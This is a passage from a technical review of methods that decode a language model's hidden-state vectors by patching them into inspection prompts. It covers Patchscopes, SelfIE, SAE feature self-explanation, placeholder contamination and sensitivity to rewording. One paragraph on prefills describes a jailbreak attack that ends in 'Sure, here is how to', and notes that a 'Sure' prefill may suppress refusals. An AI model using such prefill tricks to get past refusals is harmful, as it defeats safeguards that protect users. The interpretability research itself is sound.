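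The label words may also be easy to decode because training optimized these vectors to make the model output the labels. Decoding may therefore produce those words even if the vectors don't represent the task as an instruction. Ramati and colleagues tried some of the decoded descriptions as written prompts, which they stress is not their intended use. Accuracy was 75% on SST-2, compared with 90% for the continuous prompt, 62% compared with 96% on Subj, and 8.4% compared with 95% on AGNews. Guessing among AGNews's four topics would do better, so the model was probably not answering with valid labels.

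Another test needed no reference description because it compared the decoded text with the model's behaviour. It used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which some words are misleadingly associated with one of the answers. The inspection prompt was a question about which features the continuous prompt used. When the decoded text contained one of the misleading words, the model tended to choose the associated answer too often for inputs with that word, whereas the average bias was close to zero when the decoded text didn't contain one. The decoded words therefore had some connection to how the continuous prompt worked, though this is only a correlation.

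### Facts from the decoding model

In the PopQA test, Vicuna 13B generally described vectors from Vicuna 7B better than Vicuna 7B did. The larger model may be better at decoding them, or it may contain more information about the entities.

Li and colleagues examined this with the invented people of their PersonaQA dataset, which they also used in the cloze-prompt tests described earlier. Their description prompt lists three names on separate lines, each with one attribute, such as a country, and ends in x. Unlike the original prompt, this one fixes the type of answer. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a Llama model trained on biographies in which they had shuffled the attributes among the people. They took vectors from the first ten layers and inserted each one at the same layer. They counted an answer as accurate if the right attribute appeared anywhere in the output, and averaged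 the scores over six attributes.

| Inspected model | Decoding model | Accuracy, layers 1–10 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the biographies | Not trained | 1–3% | 0.05–0.07 |
| Trained | Not trained | 2–3% | 0.05–0.07 |
| Trained | Trained | 19–35% | 0.21–0.38 |

Training the inspected model made almost no difference when the decoding model hadn't learned the same facts. Li and colleagues conclude that the decoding model supplies most or all of the knowledge in the answers. The table doesn't include the most direct test of this, which would pair an untrained inspected model with a trained decoding model. The trained model's vectors might therefore still have contained the facts in a form that only a similarly trained model could decode. The cloze-prompt tests did include that pairing, and the decoding model still gave facts that only it had learned, which supports their conclusion.

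A decoding model that has no information about a person can still guess their attributes from the name. In the original PersonaQA data, the attributes match the cultural associations of the names, so someone called Mohammad Aziz gets a plausible country and food. The untrained pair of models reached 8% to 13% accuracy on those labels, compared with 1% to 3% on the shuffled labels.

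## How do question and instruction prompts work?

Identity and description prompts give the model a pattern to continue. A question-style prompt instead depends on a chat model's ability to answer questions about text a user supplies.

### Why a chat model can treat a vector as a message

When a chat model is given a passage and the request "Please summarize the previous passage", it summarises the passage. Chen and colleagues replaced the passage with a placeholder and patched a vector into it, so that the model would summarise whatever the vector represents.

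Question and instruction prompts can work because a patched vector reaches the upper layers in the same way as the hidden state of a real word. The vector sits where the user's message would be, so the tokens of the answer can draw on it through attention. The message is unusual, though, because one vector has to supply all its content, while a ten-token sentence would supply ten hidden states at every layer.

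In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) instead present the vector as a word and ask what the word means. This format seems better suited to a vector that stands for a single concept, while the message format suits one that may contain information from a whole passage.

A prompt for a chat model can also combine a question with a cloze phrase. The user's turn can be "What is the name of the city?", an example from Li and colleagues, and the prefill can be "The name of the city is".

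### What the prefill does

In the default prompt of SelfIE, which Chen and colleagues introduced, the user's turn contains only the placeholder, repeated five times, with no request. The model's answer begins with the prefill "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Without this prefill, a chat model would probably reply to the message instead of describing it. For example, if the vector represented a question about the weather, the model might produce a weather report.

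A request in the user's turn would also set the task, but the model could then begin by greeting the user, asking for the message again or refusing to help. A prefill rules out these openings, so the first token the model generates is already part of the description.

Refusals matter here because Chen and colleagues also read hidden states from requests for dangerous instructions. One of their source prompts was an attack that ends with "Sure, here is how to", as if the assistant had already agreed. Their own prefill also opens with "Sure" and may suppress refusals in the same way, although they don't discuss this.

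The prefill also determines how much freedom the model has. Chen and colleagues used the first three of these, and Kharlapenko and colleagues used the last two.

| Prompt | Prefill | What the model has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Sure, I'll summarize your message: | A description of any length |
| Category | Sure, the [category] mentioned in the message is: | One item of a given type |
| Forced choice | Sure, allowing me to only respond by strictly choosing between closed and open, I think the current state of wooden door is: | One of two words |
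| Meaning | The meaning of the word "x" is " | A definition |
| Repetition | 1. "x" 2. "x" 3. "x" 4. " | A copy |

The disadvantage is that each prefill assumes something about the vector. The first assumes there is a message to summarise, and the fourth assumes the vector has a meaning a dictionary could give. A model that might otherwise have answered that the message was empty has to continue with a summary. Chen and colleagues didn't test the prompt with and without its prefill, so the size of either effect is unknown.

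### A forced choice between two states

The main quantitative test of SelfIE uses TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each source prompt tells the model to track the state of things, describes a series of places and actions, and ends with the name of an object. In one example, the player is in a bedroom with a closed wooden door and tries to open an antique trunk. The vector comes from the last mention of the object, here "wooden door". It can reveal that the door is closed only if attention has carried that information from the earlier text.

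The prefill names the object and both possible states, in random order. An answer counts as correct if it contains the true state. On 3,400 samples, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat was right in 60% to 80% of cases, with higher accuracy for vectors from later source layers. Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about the object's state. That is generous, since guessing between two options already gives 50%. If the model knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, then

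accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to k = 20%, and one of 80% to k = 60%.

Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the same task. Let h be the hidden state of the object, and let c₊ and c₋ be the model's final vectors for the sentences "wooden door is closed" and "wooden door is open". The probe learns a matrix W and chooses "closed" if c₊ᵀWh is greater than c₋ᵀWh. SelfIE, which needs no training, did about as well as a probe trained on 100 samples. This result is useful for anyone without labelled data, but 100 samples are very few for fitting W, which has an entry for every pair of dimensions. They had 9,500 training samples available.

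Because the prompt mentions the door, a model might guess "closed" from its general knowledge of doors. To prevent such shortcuts, Chen and colleagues selected data on which a linear probe could do no better than chance when it received only the object or only the context. They don't report the same check for the chat model.

Accuracy in the test was also generally higher when the vector was inserted below layer 20 of the model's 80 layers. In SelfIE's prompt, the whole prefill lies between the placeholder and the answer, so attention has to carry the information across it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a late patch leaves too few layers for this. An identity prompt usually avoids this step because it ends in the placeholder, so the patched position itself produces the next token.

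### When the model ignores the options

Smaller models scored lower on TextWorld, partly because they didn't follow the instruction. These are the shares of answers that ignored both options:

| Model | Answers outside the two options |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 27.17% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 17.68% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 3.84% |

When Chen and colleagues removed the answers that didn't follow the prompt, the 7B, 13B and 70B models had similar accuracy. A model can therefore score badly partly because it fails to follow the prompt. Suppose that, at every size, 75% of the answers that followed the prompt were right and all other answers counted as wrong. The 7B model would then score about 55%, the 13B model 62% and the 70B model 72%, even though all three could read the vectors equally well.

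The filtered comparison may make the smaller models look better than they are. A model might be more likely to ignore the options when it can't interpret the vector. If so, the filter removes the hardest cases, and it removes more of them from the 7B model. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two options at the end of the prefill is one way to avoid this. Every vector then gets a result, although some results will be guesses.

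### Asking for a meaning and asking for a copy

Kharlapenko and colleagues applied question-style prompts to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in hidden-state space and tends to stand for one concept. The usual method for identifying that concept, automated interpretation, collects texts that activate the feature and asks a language model what they have in common.

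Kharlapenko and colleagues instead patched the feature's direction into Gemma 2B at layer 2 and asked, "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" The prefill ends in an opening quotation mark, so the model continues with something like a dictionary entry. A direction has no natural length, so researchers have to choose one, and the answer depends heavily on their choice. The model gave contradictory explanations when the vector was too short and vague ones when it was too long, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something ...".

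This prompt can describe a concept without naming it. One feature is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. The automated label identified the word, while the prompt produced the broader meaning. Describing the meaning may be enough for this feature, but it isn't for one that responds to words beginning with "Char". The explanations for that feature included "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and something "beautiful, pleasant, or charming". A reader couldn't infer from these definitions that the feature responds to the letters "Char".

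For such cases, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to get the token that activates the feature, without any explanation of it, with the instruction "Repeat 'X' four times exactly as it is written". The prefill contains three numbered copies of the placeholder and the opening quotation mark of the fourth. They report that this works "to some extent" and give "Char" as an example.

The repetition prompt resembles an identity prompt but may be easier for the model. In an identity prompt, the patched vector appears only once, so induction heads are not enough. In the repetition prompt, the vector has already followed an opening quotation mark several times, so induction heads might be able to produce the fourth copy.

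Failures of the repetition prompt are also easier to recognise, because a failed definition can look just like a good one. When repetition fails, the model usually outputs a blank or the word "repeat", which it probably copies from the instruction. However, the second prompt doesn't work on every feature that the first one misses, because some vectors have too little effect on the model under either prompt. For example, both prompts failed on a feature for "Sara" and "trace".

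A commenter on *Self-explaining SAE features* found another way to recover the exact word, by putting five to ten texts that activate the feature into the prompt and replacing the activating word in each with the placeholder. The model then named "compile" and "char" at every vector length from 10 to 100. The texts may explain some of this success, since a model can often guess a word that is missing from several sentences. The model's explanation of "char" as "charitable" also seems to have come from the texts, which mentioned a prison ministry. Running the same prompt without the vector would show how much the texts contribute.

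### How the explanations compare with automated labels

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared the "meaning" prompt with existing labels for half of the features in an SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2B. They generated 32 explanations per feature, using different vector lengths, and dropped features for which the vector seemed to have little effect. Llama 70B judged that the explanations agreed with the label for about 51% of the remaining features. The researchers then randomly sampled 100 of the features where Llama had found a disagreement, and marked both the explanations and the label by hand. A description of the right concept was enough under their lenient marking but earned less credit under their stricter marking.

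| Verdict | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt's explanation is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the right explanation is not in the top 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the automated label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

The prompt beats the labels 33 to 9 on the lenient count, but they are nearly tied on the strict count, at 20 to 21. The result therefore depends on whether a definition of "compile" is an acceptable answer for a feature that detects the word "compile". In both counts, both answers were correct in at least a third of the supposed disagreements, so the automatic judge's 51% was probably too low.

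Other details of the test favour the prompt. The prompt had up to 32 attempts per feature, compared with a single label. The people who marked the answers had also developed the method, and in the comments they call their own judgement a "potentially very inaccurate" measure. The labels were also weak, since they came from GPT-3.5, which was given only a few of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a stronger setup, in which Llama 3.1 70B is given 40 examples per feature. They found that labels based only on the top examples tend to be specific and miss the feature's weaker activations.

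Larger tests have since been less favourable to the prompt. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used similar prompts on 1,550 SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, trying five vector lengths for each feature and keeping the best explanation. They scored each explanation by how well it predicts where the feature is active, as a correlation multiplied by 100. Explanations from the prompts scored 36.4, and the features' existing labels scored 43.3. The decoding model was the base Llama model, which has no chat training, so a question-style prompt may have been at a disadvantage.

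*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) used chat models and nearly the same "meaning" prompt. It scored explanations by hit rate and detection. For the hit rate, the model writes short texts that fit the explanation, and the score is the share that activate the feature. For detection, a model uses the explanation to predict which existing texts activate the feature, and the F1 score accounts for both missed texts and false alarms.

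| Model and SAE | Hit rate, prompt | Hit rate, labels | Detection F1, prompt | Detection F1, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 30.1% | 36.6% | 0.577 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | 36.4% | 50.8% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | 48.1% | 50.0% | 0.538 | 0.673 |

The prompt did worse than the labels in every comparison, even though it could produce six different explanations per feature and the labels provided only one. With the 70B model, the gap almost disappeared in hit rate but not in detection.

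One example from Pepper and colleagues shows how an untrained prompt can fail. The feature responds to code that defines what a program does when an event occurs, such as a mouse click. At three vector lengths, the prompt produced "a small hill or mound of earth" (0% hit rate), a device that detects and reports events (17%), and "a formal meeting or gathering" (3%). The feature's existing label, about completing a code snippet, had a hit rate of at most 2%. Only the second answer is related to the feature, because it mentions events. All three are fluent definitions of a noun, as the prompt asks, but the feature stands for a pattern in code. Pepper and colleagues chose the example to show how much a small trained adapter can help, and they say it is cherry-picked.

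### Open questions, forced choices and repetition

Open questions are the most attractive use of these prompts, because the researcher doesn't need to know what to look for. They also have the weakest results. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, took the vector of the last token from 1,560 texts of up to 64 tokens, including encyclopedia articles, news, tweets and chat requests. They asked one question about the gist of each text and one about a detail, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with each method at its best source layer:

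| Method | Gist | Detail | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, untrained | 0.018 | 0.036 | 98.9% |
| SelfIE, untrained | 0.108 | 0.132 | 97.9% |
| Three trained decoders | 0.38–0.45 | 0.47–0.53 | 99.9–100% |

The model almost always answered, so the failure to follow instructions seen in LLaMA-2-7B can't explain the low scores. A lack of information in the vectors can't fully explain them either, because the trained decoders did much better with vectors from the same model and texts. SelfIE scored below 0.05 on both kinds of question even with Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues point out that a wrong answer to a question about a vector is hard to diagnose, because the model may have failed to extract the information or may have extracted it and then lost it while answering.

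TextWorld was an easier task because the vector came from the object in question, the source prompt had told the model to track states, and the right answer was one of two words in the prefill. The same model can therefore score low on open questions and well on a forced choice.

Open questions can still be useful for finding candidates if the researcher can run them many times. Pepper and colleagues took 500 questions like "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly without mentioning Plato. They applied the "meaning" prompt to every layer and about 20 token positions, with ten samples each, for a total of about 6,400 outputs per question. The unstated name appeared at least once for 56.4% of the questions. Even then, it appeared in well under 1% of the outputs, so a researcher who didn't already know the name would have had trouble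 picking it out.

The three formats differ in what they can reveal and in how easily a researcher can notice a failure.

| Format | What it can reveal | How it fails | Is the failure visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Content that nobody listed in advance | Fluent but wrong or vague descriptions | Rarely |
| Forced choice | Which of the listed options fits the vector better | Answers outside the options | Yes |
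| | | A guess between the options | Not in a single answer |
| Repetition | The exact word or fragment | Blanks, "repeat" or unrelated tokens | Usually |

A forced choice can't show that the true answer is missing from the list. If a door is locked and the options are "open" and "closed", the model will probably choose "closed", and the result will look like any other successful reading. Randomising the order of the options, as Chen and colleagues did, at least prevents a model from beating chance by always choosing the first one.

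Repetition prompts suit features such as "Char", but some features have no single word to repeat. In Gemma 2B, for example, one feature responds to pairs of names and another to opposites. A researcher needs a description of these features, so the "meaning" prompt is the better choice, even though its failures are harder to notice.

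## Which token should receive the vector?

Most researchers choose a placeholder that seems to mean very little, such as "x" or "?". The placeholder can still affect the answer because its meaning remains in the layers below the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this interference "placeholder contamination".

### How the placeholder gets into the answer

Suppose a description prompt ends in "x" and a researcher patches a vector in at layer 7, replacing that layer's output.

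1. The model turns "x" into an input vector and processes it through layers 1 to 7. The resulting hidden states all represent "x".
2. The patch overwrites the output of layer 7. The input vector and the outputs of layers 1 to 6 stay as they were.
3. The layers above process the patched vector and produce the first token of the answer, usually a colon.
4. To choose the next token, the model processes the colon from layer 1 upward. Attention in each layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions. At the placeholder, layers 1 to 7 therefore find the states of "x". Only layer 8 and those above it find the patched vector and what the model has computed from it.
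5. The same happens for every later token.

Patching a vector in at layer ℓ* of a model with L layers lets each later token pick up information about the placeholder in ℓ* layers and about the vector in the other L − ℓ*. In Vicuna 13B, which has 40 layers, a patch at layer 7 leaves 7 layers for the placeholder and 33 for the vector, while a patch at layer 30 leaves 30 and 10. These counts only show where contamination is possible, since attention may ignore the placeholder in many layers.

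If the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, "x" can't contaminate the first token of the answer. The model predicts that token from the hidden state at the placeholder's position, where the patch has replaced the whole running total, including everything that "x" contributed. Attention in the upper layers can't bring "x" back, because it reads only the patched position and earlier tokens, which the model processed without access to "x". The next-token test of the identity prompt scored only this first token, so contamination can't explain its results. But a description needs several tokens, and "x" can contaminate all of them after the first.

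### When the model describes the placeholder

Ghandeharioun and colleagues noticed the problem in Vicuna 13B's answers to their description prompt, where the source and target layers were the same.

| Layer | "Paris Hilton" | "James Bond" | "Dwayne Johnson" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hotel and resorts company | Fictional British secret agent | American actor and professional wrestler |
| 6 | Socialite and television personality | Code name for fictional British secret agent James Bond | Former professional wrestler and actor |
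| 7 | Placeholder for a variable or concept | Code name for a fictional British secret agent | Abbreviation for the United States |
| 8 | Variable representing any number of things or concepts | Subject of a fictional British secret agent | Variable representing any number of things or concepts |
| 10 | x is a placeholder | Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series | Variable representing any number of other options or possibilities |

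By layer 6, the model describes Paris Hilton correctly. From layer 7, it describes "x" instead. The answer is still fluent and mostly follows the template, because "x" can be described like any other entry in the list. At layer 10, the answer for James Bond mixes the two, so some information from the vector still reached the answer. The researchers also class "Abbreviation for the United States" as contamination, but this failure is harder to recognise because the answer doesn't mention a variable. Someone who didn't know the source text might take it for a finding about the vector.

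The problem doesn't affect every name or model. At layer 10, Vicuna still described Queen Victoria correctly, and Pythia 12B still described the right subject for George Washington, the *Titanic*, *Saturday Night Live* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. These are selected examples, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues left it to future work to measure how common contamination is and to explain why some models are more prone to it.

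The source and target layers also rise together in the examples, so the vector for "Hilton" may simply be harder to read at layer 7 than at layer 6. A cleaner test would keep the vector fixed and vary only the target layer. The cloze-prompt experiments on GPT-J-6B come closer, since they covered every combination of source and target layer. Success was highest when both layers were in the early to middle part of the model, and it fell at late target layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute that fall to the placeholder, because an answer could come anywhere in 20 generated tokens.

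However, a late patch also leaves the model fewer layers in which to retrieve a fact, so accuracy would probably fall even with a perfectly neutral placeholder. The same researchers explain a similar fall differently in another experiment, on questions that need two steps of reasoning, suggesting that by the late layers the model has already processed the question and copied the result to the last position. Scoring only the first generated token of the cloze answers would help separate these explanations, because the cloze prompts end in "x" and contamination therefore couldn't cause any fall that remained.

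### Patching at the embedding layer

The most direct remedy is to patch before layer 1, replacing the placeholder's input embedding. The model then never processes "x". Every hidden state at that position is computed from the patched vector, so later tokens that attend to it get no information about "x".

Pepper and colleagues patch this way. Kharlapenko and colleagues use layer 2 in their "meaning" prompt but report that the embedding layer works as well. A researcher could also keep a later target layer and block attention to the placeholder in the layers below the patch. This would hide the same states, although the model might behave differently when it can't attend to a word in its prompt.

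Removing the placeholder's states doesn't guarantee a good reading. Pepper and colleagues took vectors for Wikipedia topics from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and patched them in at the embedding layer. The untrained prompt led to the right topic in only 1.3% of cases, even with a choice of six vector lengths. When a small trained adapter rescaled each vector and added the same constant vector to all of them, the figure rose to 79.4%. The vectors must therefore have contained the topics, and no trace of the placeholder remained to interfere. The untrained prompt probably failed because vectors from the middle of the model differ from the input that layer 1 normally receives.

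Work on trained decoding models also suggests that inserting the vector at the embedding layer hurts performance. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about vectors inserted at a "?" placeholder after the second layer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the embedding instead. On Qwen3-8B, every run that did this performed significantly worse.

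One proposed explanation uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A token's state at the very bottom of the model has low similarity to its states higher up, but after that the similarity from one layer to the next is fairly stable. A vector from the middle of the model may therefore fit better after layer 2 than at the input.

This is weak evidence against the embedding layer itself. Bauer and colleagues say they ran no formal comparison, and their two methods also differed in other ways. The embedding method replaced the placeholder's state with the vector, scaled by a fixed multiplier. The other method scaled the vector to match the length of the existing state, then added it to that state. Any of these differences could have caused the gap.

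A target layer of 2 or 3 is a reasonable compromise for prompts that ask for a longer answer. The model has begun to process its input by then, and later tokens can attend to the original placeholder only in the first two or three layers.

### Choosing a neutral token

A neutral placeholder may make the leftover states less harmful, but it doesn't prevent contamination. Researchers have mostly chosen placeholders by intuition, and each common choice has its own meaning.

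| Placeholder | Where it appears | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| "x" | Description and cloze prompts | A variable or a letter |
| "?" | Identity prompts | A question or a missing value |
| "X" | "Meaning" and repetition prompts | A letter, an unknown or the number ten |
| Unknown-word token | A variant of the "meaning" prompt | Text that the vocabulary can't represent |
| Replacement character (U+FFFD) | Prompt compression | Damaged or unreadable text |

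Some vocabularies also contain special tokens reserved for later use. If such a token never appeared in training, the model should have few associations with it. But the token's embedding may be close to random, and the lower layers may process it unpredictably.

The idea of using the unknown-word token comes from an informal test by Minh Nguyen, the commenter on *Self-explaining SAE features* who also put example texts into the prompt. Nguyen was working with SAE features in Gemma 2B and had shortened the prompt to little more than "X" in quotation marks. When the vector was long, the explanations tended to be about letters and characters. Nguyen suspected that the model was treating "X" as a letter of the alphabet and replaced it with Gemma's unknown-word token.

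Nguyen judged the explanations to be more consistent, and much clearer for four features. For one of them, "Char", the model now produced the exact token about 80% of the time. Five of the six outputs posted for this version contain "char" as a separate word, compared with one of six for "X" in the same short prompt. Many of the definitions were still wrong, including "a sheet of felt" and an informal word for an interesting or charming person. The change helped the model name the fragment, but not explain what the feature responds to.

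Nguyen also tried Gemma's special tokens for the beginning and end of a text, the start and end of a turn, and padding. None of them seemed useful, and they did no better than the unknown-word token. This is a little surprising if a placeholder only needs to lack an ordinary meaning. But tokens that mark turns have a strong function, and a model may treat whatever follows them as a new message.

This evidence is very weak. One person judged the outputs by eye, on one small model and a handful of features, without a fixed number of trials. "Char" is also an awkward test case because the feature responds to a string of letters, so an answer about letters could be a partly correct reading of the vector instead of contamination from "X". The effect of vector length is puzzling too, since a longer vector should make the leftover states of "X" matter less. Perhaps the model can't interpret a vector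 that is too long and relies on the rest of the prompt instead. Nguyen also found that patching at earlier layers made the explanations clearer, which fits the contamination account, but this was another informal check on a few features.

### A test of placeholder and position

*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026) compares placeholders more systematically, though its aim is to replace a written instruction with one vector. A small trained network combines the hidden states of an instruction, such as "Given a country, return its capital", into one vector, a weighted sum. The researchers patch this vector into a placeholder and give the model only the word "Italy". If the vector preserves the instruction, the model answers "Rome".

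When vectors from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were patched into layer 2, the method was right in 85% of test cases, compared with 87% for the full written instruction and 34% for an unpatched placeholder. The placeholder was the replacement character, which software displays when it can't read a symbol. Ardoin and colleagues chose it because it is unlikely to have strong associations and always forms a single token, whatever the surrounding text. Staying a single token matters for any inspection prompt. A tokenizer may merge a question mark with the quotation mark after it, for example, and a patch meant for the question mark would then overwrite both.

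Their heatmap shows how accuracy varies with the placeholder token and with the distance between the placeholder and the token that receives the vector. It includes a version with no placeholder. Patching the replacement character at its own position was among the best settings, but only slightly better than nearby alternatives. Accuracy fell consistently as the patch moved away from the placeholder, whether towards the start of the text or towards the answer.

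The small differences between tokens are encouraging, but the choice may still matter for an inspection prompt. The target layer was 2, so the original placeholder could influence later tokens in only two layers. The answers were also short, and the model had to follow the vector instead of describing it. An inspection prompt asks what stands at the placeholder, so the model could answer "a variable", which is an unlikely answer to "Italy".

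For their finding about position, Ardoin and colleagues moved the patch and left the placeholder where it was. A patch two tokens away from the placeholder overwrites another part of the prompt, possibly one that the model needs to recognise the chat format, and leaves the placeholder's own meaning intact. The result is a good reason to check that the patch lands on the intended token, but it doesn't show where in an inspection prompt the placeholder should be.

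### One placeholder or several

Chen and colleagues repeat the placeholder five times and patch the same vector into every copy, at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. They don't compare this with a single copy, but there is a plausible reason for it. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the earlier tokens, so five identical tokens can attract more of it than one. Suppose a single copy would receive 10% of the weight and everything else 90%. If each copy is equally attractive, five copies receive

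(5 × 10) / (5 × 10 + 90) = 36%

Repeating the placeholder makes both the vector and the placeholder more prominent relative to the rest of the prompt. This could help when the model attends too little to the vector. It shouldn't reduce contamination much, because each copy also leaves its own original states in the layers below the patch.

The only direct evidence on untrained prompts is again informal. Nguyen repeated the token 10 to 50 times and noticed no improvement over using it twice. The explanations still became vague when the vector was long.

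Several placeholders are more clearly useful when each receives a different vector, because the extra vectors can add information that copies of one vector can't. *Activation Oracles* uses one "?" for each vector, so the model can draw on many positions in the source text. Bauer and colleagues asked one of these trained models why Qwen3-8B was about to change its line of reasoning. The answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with the vector from the last token alone and 2.10 with vectors from the last 50 tokens.

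### At the end or in the middle

Identity, description and cloze prompts usually end in the placeholder, while question-style prompts have more text after it. In the "meaning" prompt, for example, a closing quotation mark, the word "is" and an opening quotation mark come between the last "X" and the answer. These tokens can take in information from the original states of "X", which can contaminate even the first token of the answer. A late target layer is therefore a worse choice for these prompts than for one that ends in the placeholder.

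Text after the placeholder also has an advantage. When the placeholder ends a description prompt, the model can treat the vector as the beginning of a longer name, as when it turned "Smith" into "Smithsonian". A closing quotation mark shows that the word is complete. It is unknown which of these effects matters more for an untrained prompt, because no published test seems to compare the same placeholder at the end and in the middle with the rest of the setup unchanged.

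### Adding the vector instead of replacing the state

Some methods add the vector to the placeholder's hidden state. *Activation Oracles* does this with a vector v that has the same length as the existing state h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The new state contains equal parts of the placeholder and the vector. The placeholder's meaning now remains at the patched layer too, so it can now affect even the first token after it. A model can be trained to ignore this constant part of the input, but a model without that training has to interpret the mixture.

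In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this method. They trained Gemma 3 27B to explain SAE features and added each feature's direction at layer 16. Their prompt has no placeholder for the direction. It ends with "The target concept is:" and a few formatting tokens that cue the model to begin its answer. They added the direction to the last four of these tokens. For comparison, they added it to other parts of the prompt. The scores are the percentage of explanations that a language model judged to agree with the feature's existing label.

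| Tokens that receive the direction | Standard set (1,000 features) | Stricter set (1,000 features) | Low-numbered features (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four tokens | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| "The target concept is:" | 53.0 | 54.6 | 79.0 |
| All formatting tokens | 54.1 | 54.1 | 79.0 |
| The phrase and all formatting tokens | 52.9 | 53.1 | 80.5 |

No version is best on all three sets. With 1,000 features and a score near 50%, sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points per score, and Meng and colleagues ran each version only once. The longest span does no better than the others, so extra copies of the direction did not visibly help.

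They also compared adding the direction with mixing it in. Let n be the average length of the existing states and α the strength of the injection:

- **Adding:** h′ = h + α · n · v/‖v‖
- **Mixing:** h′ = (1 − α) · h + α · n · v/‖v‖

At strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the two methods differed by at most 2.5 points. Performance was broadly stable at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, but at 0.01 the score on the standard set fell to 18.9.

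At a strength of 0.2, mixing keeps 80% of the original state, and the trained model could still explain many of the features. But Meng and colleagues trained a separate model for each version, so each had thousands of examples to learn where the direction would appear and what to ignore. Before any training, the same model scored 1.6 on the standard set with the default prompt. The small differences between versions therefore show that a model can learn to use many kinds of placeholder, but they are little evidence of which one an untrained model would handle best.

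## How much does rewording the prompt change the answer?

Besides the one-token placeholder, the researcher has to choose the words around it. In ordinary prompting, such choices can matter a great deal. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) cites studies, including one from 2023 by Sclar and colleagues, that found large differences in performance after formatting changes. For inspection prompts, Li and colleagues ran the main direct test. They reworded cloze prompts and measured how often the answers were still right.

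### Four paraphrases of six prompts

Li and colleagues started with one cloze prompt for each of six facts: a country's currency, the country a food comes from, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product and the constellation of a star. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four paraphrases of each. These are the prompts for two of the tasks:

| Prompt | Currency | Origin of a food |
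|---|---|---|
| Original | The official currency of x | The birthplace of origin for x |
| Paraphrase 1 | The monetary unit of x | The birthplace of x |
| Paraphrase 2 | The legal tender of x | The native country of x |
| Paraphrase 3 | The national currency of x | Which country does it come from? x |
| Paraphrase 4 | What is the official currency? x | What is the country of origin? x |

The experiment compared two methods of decoding vectors from source layer 15, apparently of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model used for most of the paper. Patchscopes patches a single vector into a decoding model that has not been fine-tuned for the task. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) gives the vectors of all the source tokens at once to a decoding model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states. An answer was correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens.

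Rewording the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points for Patchscopes and 4.4 points for LIT across the tasks and paraphrases. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods are "(overly) sensitive to phrasings". They also report that paraphrase 1 lowered accuracy on the food task by as much as 60%.

### What the averages hide

The smaller fall for Patchscopes does not make it the more robust method, because it had much less accuracy to lose. With source layer 15 and the first layer as the target, Li and colleagues report Patchscopes scores between 4% and 22% on the six tasks. The mean is 10% or 12%, depending on which of two slightly different tables one uses. LIT averages 61% at the same source layer. If the paraphrase test started from these scores, the relative falls are:

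- **Patchscopes:** 1.4 points out of 10 to 12, or about 12% to 15% of its correct answers
- **LIT:** 4.4 points out of 61, or about 7%

By this measure, rewording hurt Patchscopes, the untrained method, more. But if Li and colleagues counted an answer from any target layer, as in their main experiments, Patchscopes would have started from a higher score, so its relative fall would be smaller.

The 60% must also be a relative fall. On the food task at layer 15, Patchscopes started at about 10% and LIT at 30%, so neither could fall by 60 points. Li and colleagues don't name the method in the sentence that gives the figure. For LIT, it would mean a drop from 30% to about 12%, and for Patchscopes a drop from about 10% to 4%. An 18-point drop is serious for anyone who chose that wording, but it would add only 0.75 points to the average fall across all 24 combinations of six tasks and four paraphrases.

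Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average. If two paraphrases raise accuracy by 10 points and two lower it by 10, the average change is zero, even though the best and worst prompts are 20 points apart. Li and colleagues therefore also plot each prompt separately and report significant gaps between paraphrases, even for LIT.

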